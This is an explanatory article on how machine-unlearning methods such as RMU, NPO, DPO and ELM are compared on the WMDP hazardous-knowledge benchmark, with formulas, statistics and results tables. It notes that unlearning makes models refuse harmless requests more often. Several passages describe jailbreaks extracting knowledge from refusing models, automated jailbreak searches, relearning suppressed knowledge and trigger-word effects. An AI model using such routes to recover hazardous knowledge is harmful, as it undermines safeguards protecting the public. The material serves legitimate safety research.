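# How unlearning methods compare on the WMDP hazardous-knowledge benchmark

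## The WMDP questions and how unlearning is scored on them

Machine unlearning means training an existing model to lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public test of how well this works on dangerous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options. Researchers test a language model on these questions before and after applying an unlearning method. They hope accuracy will fall to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing, while the model does as well as before on ordinary tests. Whether a lower score makes one method better than another depends first on what the questions test and how small a difference the benchmark can detect.

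The idea of unlearning comes from privacy law. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), engineers and policymakers have looked to it since around 2016 as a way to comply with the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. If someone asks a company to delete their records, the company can easily do so, but a model trained on them may have memorised them. In such a case, the target is a finite list of records, and success is clearly defined, at least in theory, as the model behaving as if it had never been trained on them.

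Removing a capability is harder to define, because nobody has a list of every sentence in the training data that would help someone make a virus more transmissible. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning for this reason. They also point out that a model that has lost one chemical synthesis route may work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it kept. Much of the knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers, so even successful removal makes the model less useful to defenders.

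Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusal) can bring it out. Unlearning is attractive because it aims to remove the knowledge itself, leaving nothing for a jailbreak to bring out. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says the unwanted behaviour should stay gone under extraction attacks, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, and after small amounts of further training. It also warns that current methods often fall short.

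*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal formally using a forget set, the texts that specify what the model should lose, and a retain set, the texts that specify what it should keep. After training, the model should give low probability to the answers in the forget set and to rephrasings of them. Its outputs on everything else should stay close to the original model's. WMDP requires a very loose reading of "rephrasings", because the training texts are scientific papers and code documentation, while the test consists of exam questions that the method never sees.

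### How experts wrote and screened the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built WMDP with the data company Scale AI and first released it in March 2024. According to the center's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, the consortium that developed it included more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners. The work cost over $200,000.

A public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard and draws its questions from the middle one. The lowest level is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as what a mitochondrion does. The highest includes things like a recipe for smallpox, which no question touches. The middle level includes expert-level virology and the groundwork for finding software vulnerabilities. Each question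 covers a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something worse. Research on making pathogens more transmissible, for example, is a precursor to designing new viruses. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, so the question writers asked about those components, favouring the ones with mainly offensive uses.

Specialists in each field based the questions on a threat model, which describes the steps an attacker would take. In biology, these steps run from choosing an agent through designing, building and testing it, and in cybersecurity from reconnaissance to keeping control of a compromised machine. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped anything that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitivity, and outside lawyers reviewed the whole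 set against US export-control rules.

This approach assumes that a model that loses the middle level of knowledge also loses the top level. The Center for AI Safety has some evidence for this, since unlearning aimed at the public material also lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions it had withheld. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. They also concede that multiple-choice questions can miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks.

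The first release of the benchmark had 4,157 questions, and the preprint's abstract still gives that number. The version that Li and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning has 3,668: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. According to the project's README file, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, the maintainers removed cybersecurity questions on 23 April 2024 that were too long to run conveniently, along with biosecurity questions that were not dual-use enough, which people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had helped to identify. Biosecurity lost 247 questions, cybersecurity 238 and chemistry 4. The shorter version replaced the old one on every download site, so "WMDP" now normally means the 3,668 questions. Scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable, because the maintainers did not pick the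 discarded questions at random.

Many biosecurity questions test recall of specialist facts. One published sample question asks which of four mutations often appears in a certain region of the poliovirus genome when the virus adapts to cell culture. In cybersecurity, 1,242 of the 1,987 questions concern finding vulnerabilities and building tools to exploit them, and many of these require the model to interpret assembly code, source code or network packets. This is closer to using a skill than recalling a fact, which may partly explain why models score much lower on cybersecurity before unlearning.

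### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to test a new method on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters that Li and colleagues used for most of their experiments. The team first runs the unmodified model on WMDP and on the tests of general ability as a baseline.

It then needs a forget set. WMDP's biosecurity texts are biomedical papers from PubMed, including those the experts used to write the questions. The cybersecurity texts are passages from GitHub, which Li and colleagues found by searching for terms such as "binary exploitation" and "firewall bypass". They then had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical content and kept those that scored 9 or 10. The biosecurity texts are therefore much closer to the test questions than the cybersecurity texts are, which should make the biosecurity score easier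 to lower.

The usual retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on miscellaneous subjects. Li and colleagues also prepared retain sets of general biology papers and ordinary programming texts, but they found that their own method, RMU, worked better when the retain texts did not resemble the forget texts. Training on texts about related subjects tended to restore the knowledge that RMU had just removed. The drawback is that Wikitext contains little information about where ordinary virology ends and hazardous virology begins.

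The next step is training, where the methods differ. Each changes the model's weights so that its behaviour gets worse on the forget set and stays the same on the retain set.

The team then scores the new model with a standard program, the LM Evaluation Harness, which gives it one question at a time without worked examples. Each question is followed by four options labelled A to D and the word "Answer:". For every word or fragment that could come next, the model computes a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable continuation. The program compares only the logits for the four letters and takes the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer.

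This procedure takes little compute and is repeatable, but the model cannot refuse to answer. Even a model that would write gibberish if left to itself gets an answer on every question, because one of the four logits is always the highest. A slight preference for the right letter also scores the same as near-certainty. In Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the version in a collection of tests from the UK government, the model instead has to write out "ANSWER:" and a letter. A badly damaged model may fail to produce any letter and could then score well below 25% for reasons unrelated to biology, so scores from the two procedures are not directly comparable.

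Last, the team checks how much general ability the model has kept. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and the harness scores it in the same way as WMDP. Because the overall score is an average across subjects, it can hide a large loss in one of them. RMU halved Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions but lowered the overall score by only one point. MMLU also reveals little about whether the model can still hold a conversation, since the scoring uses only the four answer letters. Teams test conversation with MT-Bench, in which the model answers open requests over several turns and GPT-4 grades the replies from 1 to 10. A model can do much better on one test than on the other. SCRUB, an older method that Li and colleagues tried, lowered Zephyr's MMLU accuracy from 58% to 51% and its MT-Bench grade from 7.3 to 1.4.

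Such comparisons normally test models on chemistry without trying to unlearn it. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn it because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to general ability. They had the same concern, to a lesser degree, about cybersecurity, where most knowledge is also useful for defence. They expected unlearning to be most beneficial for biosecurity. One of their examples is that a model can forget the history of bioweapons programmes without becoming much worse at helping to develop countermeasures.

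### How far each score can fall

Accuracy before unlearning differs widely between domains, so a ten-point drop does not mean the same thing in each. The table gives the accuracy that Li and colleagues measured before unlearning, with the distance to 25% in brackets.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 (38.7) | 44.0 (19.0) | 45.8 (20.8) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 (49.8) | 52.0 (27.0) | 55.2 (30.2) |
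| Yi-34B | 75.3 (50.3) | 49.7 (24.7) | 58.6 (33.6) |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 (57.2) | 55.3 (30.3) | 64.7 (39.7) |

Zephyr scores only about 19 points above chance on cybersecurity, half its margin on biosecurity. A method that removed the same share of knowledge from both would therefore look twice as effective on biosecurity when measured by points lost. Similarly, if Zephyr ends at 30% accuracy on both subjects, it has kept 13% of its original margin over chance on biosecurity and 26% on cybersecurity.

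Correcting a model's initial accuracy for guessing gives an estimate of how many answers it has learned. If it has learned a fraction k of the answers and picks at random among the four options on the other questions, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. By this estimate, Zephyr has learned about 52% of the biosecurity answers and 25% of the cybersecurity answers. These figures are rough because real models also rule out some options and guess among the others. Still, an unlearning method may have little to remove on three quarters of the cybersecurity questions.

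### Sampling error and paired tests

Small differences between methods can also be luck. The standard calculation starts from a single question. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and let p be the probability of a right answer. The mean is p, and the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The average of n independent answers has a variance n times smaller, so its standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

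SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

At chance level p is 0.25 and p(1 − p) is 0.1875. The rest follows from the number of questions.

| Part of WMDP | Questions | Standard error at 25% | 95% range for a pure guesser | Gap needed between two models, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1,273 | 1.2 points | 22.6–27.4% | 3.4 points |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 1.0 points | 23.1–26.9% | 2.7 points |
| Chemistry | 408 | 2.1 points | 20.8–29.2% | 5.9 points |

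Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a benchmark score has sampling error even if the model picks the same letters every time, because the questions are themselves a sample. Other experts, or the same ones on another day, would have written different questions about the same subject, and researchers care about the subject. This reasoning fits WMDP well, since its questions were designed to stand in for a larger body of knowledge.

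The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is doubtful here. The experts drew many biosecurity questions from published papers, and a model that has forgotten one paper may miss every question that came from it. Miller shows that allowing for related questions made the standard error 1.9 times as large on one other test and three times as large on a second. Messing (2026), as reported in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. The figure of 1.2 points for biosecurity is therefore probably a minimum. It also leaves out how much the results can vary when training is repeated with a different random seed.

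The last column of the table concerns two models that both score near 25%. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 1.7 points for biosecurity, and the gap has to exceed 1.96 times that to be significant at the usual 5% level. But two unlearned versions of Zephyr take the same exam, so their errors are usually not independent. If some questions are easy for both, the luck of having drawn those questions raises both scores and cancels out of the difference. A paired test makes use of this by comparing the models question by question. In Miller's notation its standard error is

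SE_paired = sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions.

Suppose two methods leave biosecurity accuracy at 27% and 25%, a difference of 25 questions. If the two models' results were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 490 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1.4 to +5.4 points. Because that interval includes zero, the scores would not show that either model retains more knowledge. If the models instead differed on only 95 questions, with the first alone right on 60 and the second alone right on 35, their scores would be the same, but the interval would run from 0.5 to 3.5 points and would indicate that the first model retains more. Smaller tests need larger differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question coding benchmark,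 on which two models that score around 50% need to be 11 points apart for an unpaired test to distinguish them.

A paired test is more precise than an unpaired one only to the extent that the two models' results are correlated. If both models have been reduced to independent guessing, the correlation is near zero and pairing doesn't help. If both answer "A" to everything, they agree on every question and get identical scores. Distinguishing these cases requires the models' answers to individual questions, so readers who have only the two published averages must use the wider margins in the table.

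## Methods that change activations, likelihoods or preferences

Most of the methods that researchers compare on WMDP train the model to reduce a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. L_forget is small when the model does badly on the forget set, L_retain is small when it does well on the retain set, and λ sets the weight on L_retain. If λ is zero, nothing protects the model's general ability, and if λ is very large, the model hardly changes. A method's ranking therefore depends partly on how carefully λ was chosen.

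The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss on the retain texts or a penalty for departing from the original model on those texts. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) sorts twelve methods by whether this loss disrupts the model's internal activations, drives its predictions away from the original model's, or trains it to refuse. The twelve include ELM, LAT and TAR, which also involve distillation or training against a simulated attacker.

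### Scrambled activations: CUT, RMU and RR

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. CUT, RMU and RR alter the activations partway through the series, so that later layers receive unusable activations whenever the input resembles a forget text.

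CUT, or contrastive unlearn tuning, came first. Li and colleagues announced it together with the benchmark. It starts from a list of keywords such as "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing". For each keyword, the original model processes two prompts, "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and the difference between the two sets of activations at some layer gives a control vector:

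v = h_orig(novice prompt) − h_orig(expert prompt)

The vector is supposed to point towards not knowing about the subject. In training, each batch of forget texts gets one of these vectors, picked at random, and the forget loss is the squared distance between the new model's activations and a shifted copy of the old ones:

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − (h_orig(x) + c·v)‖²

The number c sets the size of the shift. The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and original activations on Wikitext. Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity together by alternating updates between the two. They computed the loss at a single layer and changed only the weights of that layer and the two below it, which saved enough memory to apply the method to a model with 34 billion parameters.

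RMU, the method in the version of the paper that appeared at the 2024 conference, keeps this retain loss but has no keywords or prompts. Its forget loss is

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

where u is a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout training. Li and colleagues had argued in the CUT version that control vectors were more precise than a generic direction. The method that replaced CUT uses a generic direction.

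CUT's target is a sum that includes the original activation, so different forget texts have different targets, and the targets preserve what distinguishes the texts. RMU uses the same target for every token of every forget text. If training brought the loss to zero, the layer would give the same output for a paper on poliovirus as for one on anthrax, and later layers would receive the same input for both. In practice, training stops well before that. RMU also leaves the weights outside the few trained layers unchanged, so any knowledge stored in them remains, and RMU can only prevent the model from using it.

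Repeating RMU with a new random seed changes the direction of u less than the word "random" suggests. According to Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, each entry of u is drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 before the vector is scaled to length one. Because all the entries are positive, two independent draws of u have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, while truly random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero.

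In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues show theoretically that steering a middle layer in this way lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it produces. A variant called Adaptive RMU sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length on the same text, instead of using one c for all texts. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) had complained in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that c needs extensive tuning.

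On hazardous prompts, this kind of training typically produces gibberish. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one biosecurity and one cybersecurity prompt. The search got answers out of the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the CUT version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the CUT model's activations. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. This is some evidence that CUT had done more than suppress the final answer, though a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Like RMU, CUT greatly lowered the MMLU score in virology. It did the same in computer security but left the scores in college biology and college computer science largely intact.

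Zou and colleagues, who include several of the people behind WMDP, designed RR to stop chat models from completing harmful answers, and other researchers later applied it to WMDP's forget texts. RR compares the new activation with the original one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

L_forget = average of max(0, cos(h(x), h_orig(x)))

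Training turns the activation until it is perpendicular to the original. The loss takes the maximum with zero so that training stops there, because a vector pointing in the opposite direction would contain the same information with the sign reversed. The loss ignores the activation's length, so it has no coefficient c to tune. Unlike RMU, it also allows different forget texts to keep different activations, as long as each is perpendicular to its own original.

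In Zou and colleagues' schedule, the weight on the forget loss falls steadily from α to α/2 during training, while the weight on the retain loss rises from zero to α/2. The model therefore loses the harmful activations first and recovers its ordinary ones afterwards. Training changes only small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, not the original weights.

When the team tried RMU's loss in the same set-up, training failed to converge. Drawing a new random vector at every step worked if all its entries were positive and failed if they were centred on zero, probably because positive vectors share an average direction, while centred ones average out to zero and so provide no target. The failure of RMU's loss is limited evidence against RMU, since the task and training data were different and Li and colleagues had no such trouble on WMDP.

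RR did little harm to fluency in these experiments. MT-Bench scores fell from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. But Llama's rate of refusing harmless requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The norms of activations on harmful text also often grew much larger, although no term in the loss rewards this.

### Lowering the likelihood: gradient ascent and GradDiff

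Gradient ascent leaves the activations alone and works on the model's predictions. A language model learns by making its training texts more probable, and gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. The forget loss is then

L_forget = average of log π(y|x)

This loss has no minimum. Reducing a text's probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 lowers the loss by 2.3, and reducing it from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 billion lowers it by another 2.3. Each training step therefore keeps changing the weights about as much as the first did, long after the model has stopped being able to produce the text. Because the model uses the same weights for everything else, these changes eventually ruin its general ability.

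Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They observed it on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model about 200 fictitious authors and then make it forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting peaked at the sixth gradient step and then declined drastically. A practitioner could stop early, but the best stopping point varied from case to case with no visible pattern.

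GradDiff (gradient difference) adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set to the gradient ascent loss. On a TOFU task in *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), gradient ascent reduced a combined score of general ability from 0.62 to zero, while GradDiff left it at 0.56. However, the sum of the two losses still has no minimum, so the model can always lower it further by making the forget texts even less likely. The retain loss counteracts side effects only where they show up in the retain texts, so using Wikitext as the retain set does not directly protect conversation or arithmetic.

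### A push that fades: NPO and SimNPO

NPO limits the push. It derives from direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues treated the forget text as a rejected answer and left out the preferred one, which gives

L_forget = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β), with r = π(y|x) / π_orig(y|x)

The ratio r compares the text's probability now with its probability under the original model, and β is a setting chosen in advance. The loss cannot fall below zero, and it approaches zero as the text becomes very unlikely. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

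W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the weight W are both 1. With β at 1, once the text has become ten times less likely, W is 2 × 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.18.

| Probability of the text relative to the original model | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 1/10,000,000,000 | 1 | almost 0 | 0.18 |

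As β approaches 0, NPO's gradient approaches that of gradient ascent. On WMDP, Fan, Wang and colleagues tried values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. These values make NPO less like gradient ascent than the last column suggests, because r is measured over a whole passage. If each token in a 100-token passage becomes half as likely, r is 2^−100, and with β at 0.1 the weight drops to 0.002.

Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, whereas NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The proof assumes that the forget examples have little in common, but virology papers have much in common. In their TOFU experiments, though, NPO remained stable where gradient ascent collapsed. Adding a retain loss improved both forgetting and general ability, up to a point. They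 suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes fluent sentences with the wrong names.

NPO's weights fade too late to prevent all damage. Fan, Liu and colleagues point out that every text starts with a weight of about 1, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent early in training, when they saw general ability fall most. They also found an imbalance between long and short answers. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a long answer has more influence on training than a short one. Long answers also tend to be easier to forget, since the original model assigned them lower probability. On one TOFU task, NPO scored 0.81 for forgetting on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

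SimNPO, their remedy, drops the original model from the formula and divides by the number of tokens, |y|. If p is the average probability per token (the geometric mean), the weight becomes

W = (1/|y|) · 2p^β / (1 + p^β)

Under SimNPO, a text gets a large update if the model still assigns it high probability, whatever probability the original model gave it. On TOFU, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forgetting and NPO 0.79, with about the same general ability (0.58 and 0.57). The gain in retained knowledge was much larger on the books part of MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, where SimNPO scored 48 and NPO 24. Some of this advantage may not carry over to WMDP. If a team cuts the papers to be forgotten into passages of equal length, the length factor 1/|y| is the same for all of them and only lowers the effective learning rate.

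*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the opposite. SimNPO often drifted far from the original model and lost much of its general ability even with a retain loss, which the paper attributes to the lack of a comparison with the original model. The formulas suggest a further reason: β has a different effect in the two methods. Suppose again that β is 0.1 and that each token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. For a passage of 100 tokens, NPO's weight falls from 1 to 0.002, while SimNPO's weight, leaving aside the constant 1/|y|, falls only from 0.97 to 0.93. SimNPO's weight reaches one half only when the average token has a probability of about 1 in 59,000. Searching the same small values of β for both methods therefore makes SimNPO behave much like plain gradient ascent, whereas a larger β would make its weight fall sooner.

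### Refusal as the goal: DPO and IDK+AP

None of the losses so far specifies what the model should answer instead. DPO can supply this if a refusal such as "I don't know" takes the place of the preferred answer:

L_forget = −(1/β) · average of log σ(β · log r_refusal − β · log r_answer)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), and the two ratios compare the new model with the original, as in NPO. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely or the original answer becomes less likely. Refusals are usually very unlikely at first, so training can lower the loss a lot just by making them more likely.

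A simpler method, IDK, trains the model directly on questions paired with refusals, without the comparison. Both methods need questions, but WMDP's biosecurity forget set consists of papers, so Fan, Wang and colleagues first had GPT-4o turn the papers into questions and answers.

The typical damage is that the model refuses too often. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual retain loss does not prevent this. Questions to forget look like questions to keep, so training the model to refuse the former also makes it likely to refuse the latter. The retain loss protects the probability of the correct answer, which IDK hardly lowers. IDK instead raises the probability of a refusal, which the retain loss does not directly target.

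Their answer preservation loss (the AP in IDK+AP) does. For each question in the retain set, it compares the correct answer with a refusal under the current model:

L_retain = −(1/β) · average of log σ(β · log[π(answer) / π(refusal)])

This loss also adjusts the size of its gradient, so the correction is strong only when the model is close to refusing something it should answer. With β at 1, the gradient's weight is about 0.001 when the answer is a thousand times as likely as the refusal, and 0.5 when the two are equally likely.

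Yuan and colleagues tested these methods by making Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people while remembering others. In the table, "other people" is a combined score from 0 to 1 for answers about people the model should still know. The remaining columns show percent accuracy on MMLU, short trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). All methods except IDK+AP use the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

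| Method | Other people | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 63.8 | 51.1 | 75.5 |
| GradDiff | 0.24 | 58.8 | 7.4 | 27.1 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| DPO | 0.00 | 62.2 | 8.6 | 72.5 |
| IDK | 0.00 | 62.5 | 24.8 | 74.5 |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 62.0 | 33.6 | 73.2 |

MMLU scores barely reflect some of the worst damage from these methods. DPO lowers the MMLU score by less than two points but leaves the model unable to answer questions about people it was supposed to remember. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA scores fall so much because the benchmark's short questions and answers resemble the forget set in form. WMDP's papers and code have a different form, so unlearning them may damage other abilities instead.

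IDK+AP is the best of the refusal methods in this table, but Fan, Wang and colleagues found that it did markedly more harm than DPO when they applied both to WMDP. They blame the IDK half of the loss, which keeps pushing the refusal's probability towards certainty, whereas DPO only requires the refusal to become more likely relative to the original answer. Their explanation is supported by a test in which they ran a short round of DPO before switching to IDK+AP, and the model kept more of its general ability. The retain set may also matter. Yuan and colleagues used questions about people as retain data to protect the model's answers to other questions about people. When they unlearned TOFU in successive parts until only a tenth remained as retain data, the model trained with IDK+AP lost most of its general knowledge. Adding unrelated instructions to the retain set largely prevented this.

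### Harmless questions that contain a forget-set word

According to Dang, Hoang and colleagues, after unlearning with either activation or preference methods, a single word from the forget set can disrupt the model's answer to a harmless question. They compare the effect to a backdoor, in which an attacker plants a trigger word during training. Unlearning ties words in the forget texts to disrupted activations, so those words cause disruption wherever they occur. To teach the model to tolerate such disturbances, they add a little random noise to its activations on retain texts during training.

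To explain why the weakness is shared, they argue that disturbing an activation and raising the loss amount to the same thing. If v is a small random disturbance with mean zero and variance μ in each direction, the average loss on a forget text becomes approximately

loss(h + v) ≈ loss(h) + (μ/2) · Tr(H)

where Tr(H) sums the curvature of the loss over all directions. If the loss curves upwards, noise raises it, which is what gradient ascent and NPO do directly. The argument fits RMU only loosely. RMU's displacement is large and always goes in the same direction, while the approximation needs one that is small and averages to zero.

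### What each design predicts for a four-option test

The standard WMDP score depends only on which of the letters A to D has the highest logit. None of these forget losses involves those letters, so their effect on the score is a by-product and should differ between designs.

After RMU, the later layers receive activations close to c·u for a question that resembles the forget texts, almost regardless of its content. The logits for the answer letters then depend on how those layers happen to respond to a strange input, so their order should have little to do with the right answer. If the response is nearly the same each time, the model will give the same letter throughout, and its score will be the share of questions for which that letter is correct. CUT and RR leave more differences between questions, so the choice of letter could vary more. All three methods depend on the model detecting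 that a question resembles the forget texts, so a question that tests the same knowledge in unfamiliar wording may be unaffected.

Gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO should push the logits of all four answer letters down together. Fan, Wang and colleagues observed this with NPO, while RMU mainly reordered the letters. Lowering the logits together, or shrinking the gaps between them, does not lower the score if the correct letter still has the highest logit. Suppose the correct letter has a logit of 12 and the others have 9, 8 and 8. Subtracting 15 from each logit or dividing each by 100 leaves the correct letter highest. Accuracy falls only when the gaps are so small that unrelated disturbances decide the order. A model can therefore be badly damaged and still score well above 25%, or score 25% because it can no longer answer questions of any kind.

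The standard score can completely miss the intended effect of DPO and IDK+AP. Suppose a model responds to a hazardous question by assigning 97% probability to "Sorry", 2% to the correct letter and less to each of the other letters. It would refuse in conversation, but the scoring program compares only the letters' probabilities and marks the question as correct. Training on refusals alone puts little pressure on the model to change how it ranks the letters, so its forget score could stay near the original. DPO also directly lowers the probability of the original answer, which may change that ranking somewhat. The Inspect version of the test counts the same refusal as a wrong answer.

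A model that has never learned a subject tends to make up answers about it rather than refuse or produce gibberish. Yuan and colleagues tested a model trained on TOFU with the authors to be forgotten left out. It answered questions about those authors fluently, and GPT-4o judged 74% of the answers to be hallucinations. On a four-option test, such a model would pick plausible options and get about a quarter right, the same score as a model whose activations RMU has scrambled.

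## Methods that use distillation or adversarial training

Two models with the same WMDP score may respond differently to further training. A model that never learned virology has to learn it from scratch, while one altered by RMU may need only a small correction to its weights. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Researchers call it relearning when such training brings back suppressed knowledge. Ordinary forget scores don't measure relearning, because teams compute them right after unlearning.

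Several methods are designed to make unlearning more durable. UNDO uses distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. LAT and TAR use adversarial training, which trains the model against simulated attacks. ELM and DUET also use distillation, but they are designed mainly to keep text fluent and resist hostile prompts.

### Why a perfect teacher is not enough

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how well a model resists relearning after it is trained to imitate one that never learned the material. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's predictions in both languages until the predictions were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model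 had forgotten Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did.

A student that started from random weights and copied the same oracle relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle itself. The result was similar when the skills to forget were multiplication and division. A student's starting weights therefore matter as well as its teacher. ELM and DUET start from the original model's weights, so they may leave knowledge that is easy to bring back even if the student copies its teacher perfectly.

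### A novice as teacher: ELM

In ELM (erasure of language memory), the teacher is the original model with adjusted predictions. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, run each forget text through the original model three times: on its own, after a prefix that attributes it to an expert and after a prefix that attributes it to a novice. They combine the three sets of next-token probabilities into a target:

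P_target(token) ∝ P(token) · [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

The exponent η controls how much the probabilities change. Suppose the next word could be a technical term, a vague word or a neutral one, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The expert prefix changes these to 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25, and the novice prefix changes them to 0.35, 0.2 and 0.45. When η is 1, the target probabilities are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44, so the technical term becomes the least likely of the three. When η is 2, its probability falls to about 0.06.

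By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the odds, implied by the model's own probabilities, that a novice rather than an expert wrote the text. ELM thus makes the model less likely to produce text that, by these odds, an expert would have written. CUT used the same contrast between novice and expert prompts but applied it to activations. ELM's target is a set of word probabilities, which at least describes a possible way of writing.

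The forget loss is the cross-entropy between the new model's predictions and this target. The retain loss is the cross-entropy between the new model's predictions and the original model's unadjusted predictions on other texts. Neither loss trains the model on how to continue after writing a novice's word, and small models tend to continue with gibberish. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a third loss, which trains the model on passages generated from the target distribution. They found this loss unnecessary for models with 32 billion parameters or more.

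Some taxonomies classify ELM as a refusal method, presumably because it specifies a replacement for the unwanted answer. That replacement is meant to be uninformed text, but in practice the output can mix uninformed text with refusal. When prompted about the genomes of two virus families, Zephyr with ELM generated "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant", followed by a statement that the subject was too dangerous to pursue.

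Training used LoRA adapters in the early layers, with 5,000 short passages on biosecurity and 1,000 on cybersecurity. The table shows scores before and after unlearning.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 7.3 → 7.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 | 5.6 → 4.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 7.8 → 7.7 |
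| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

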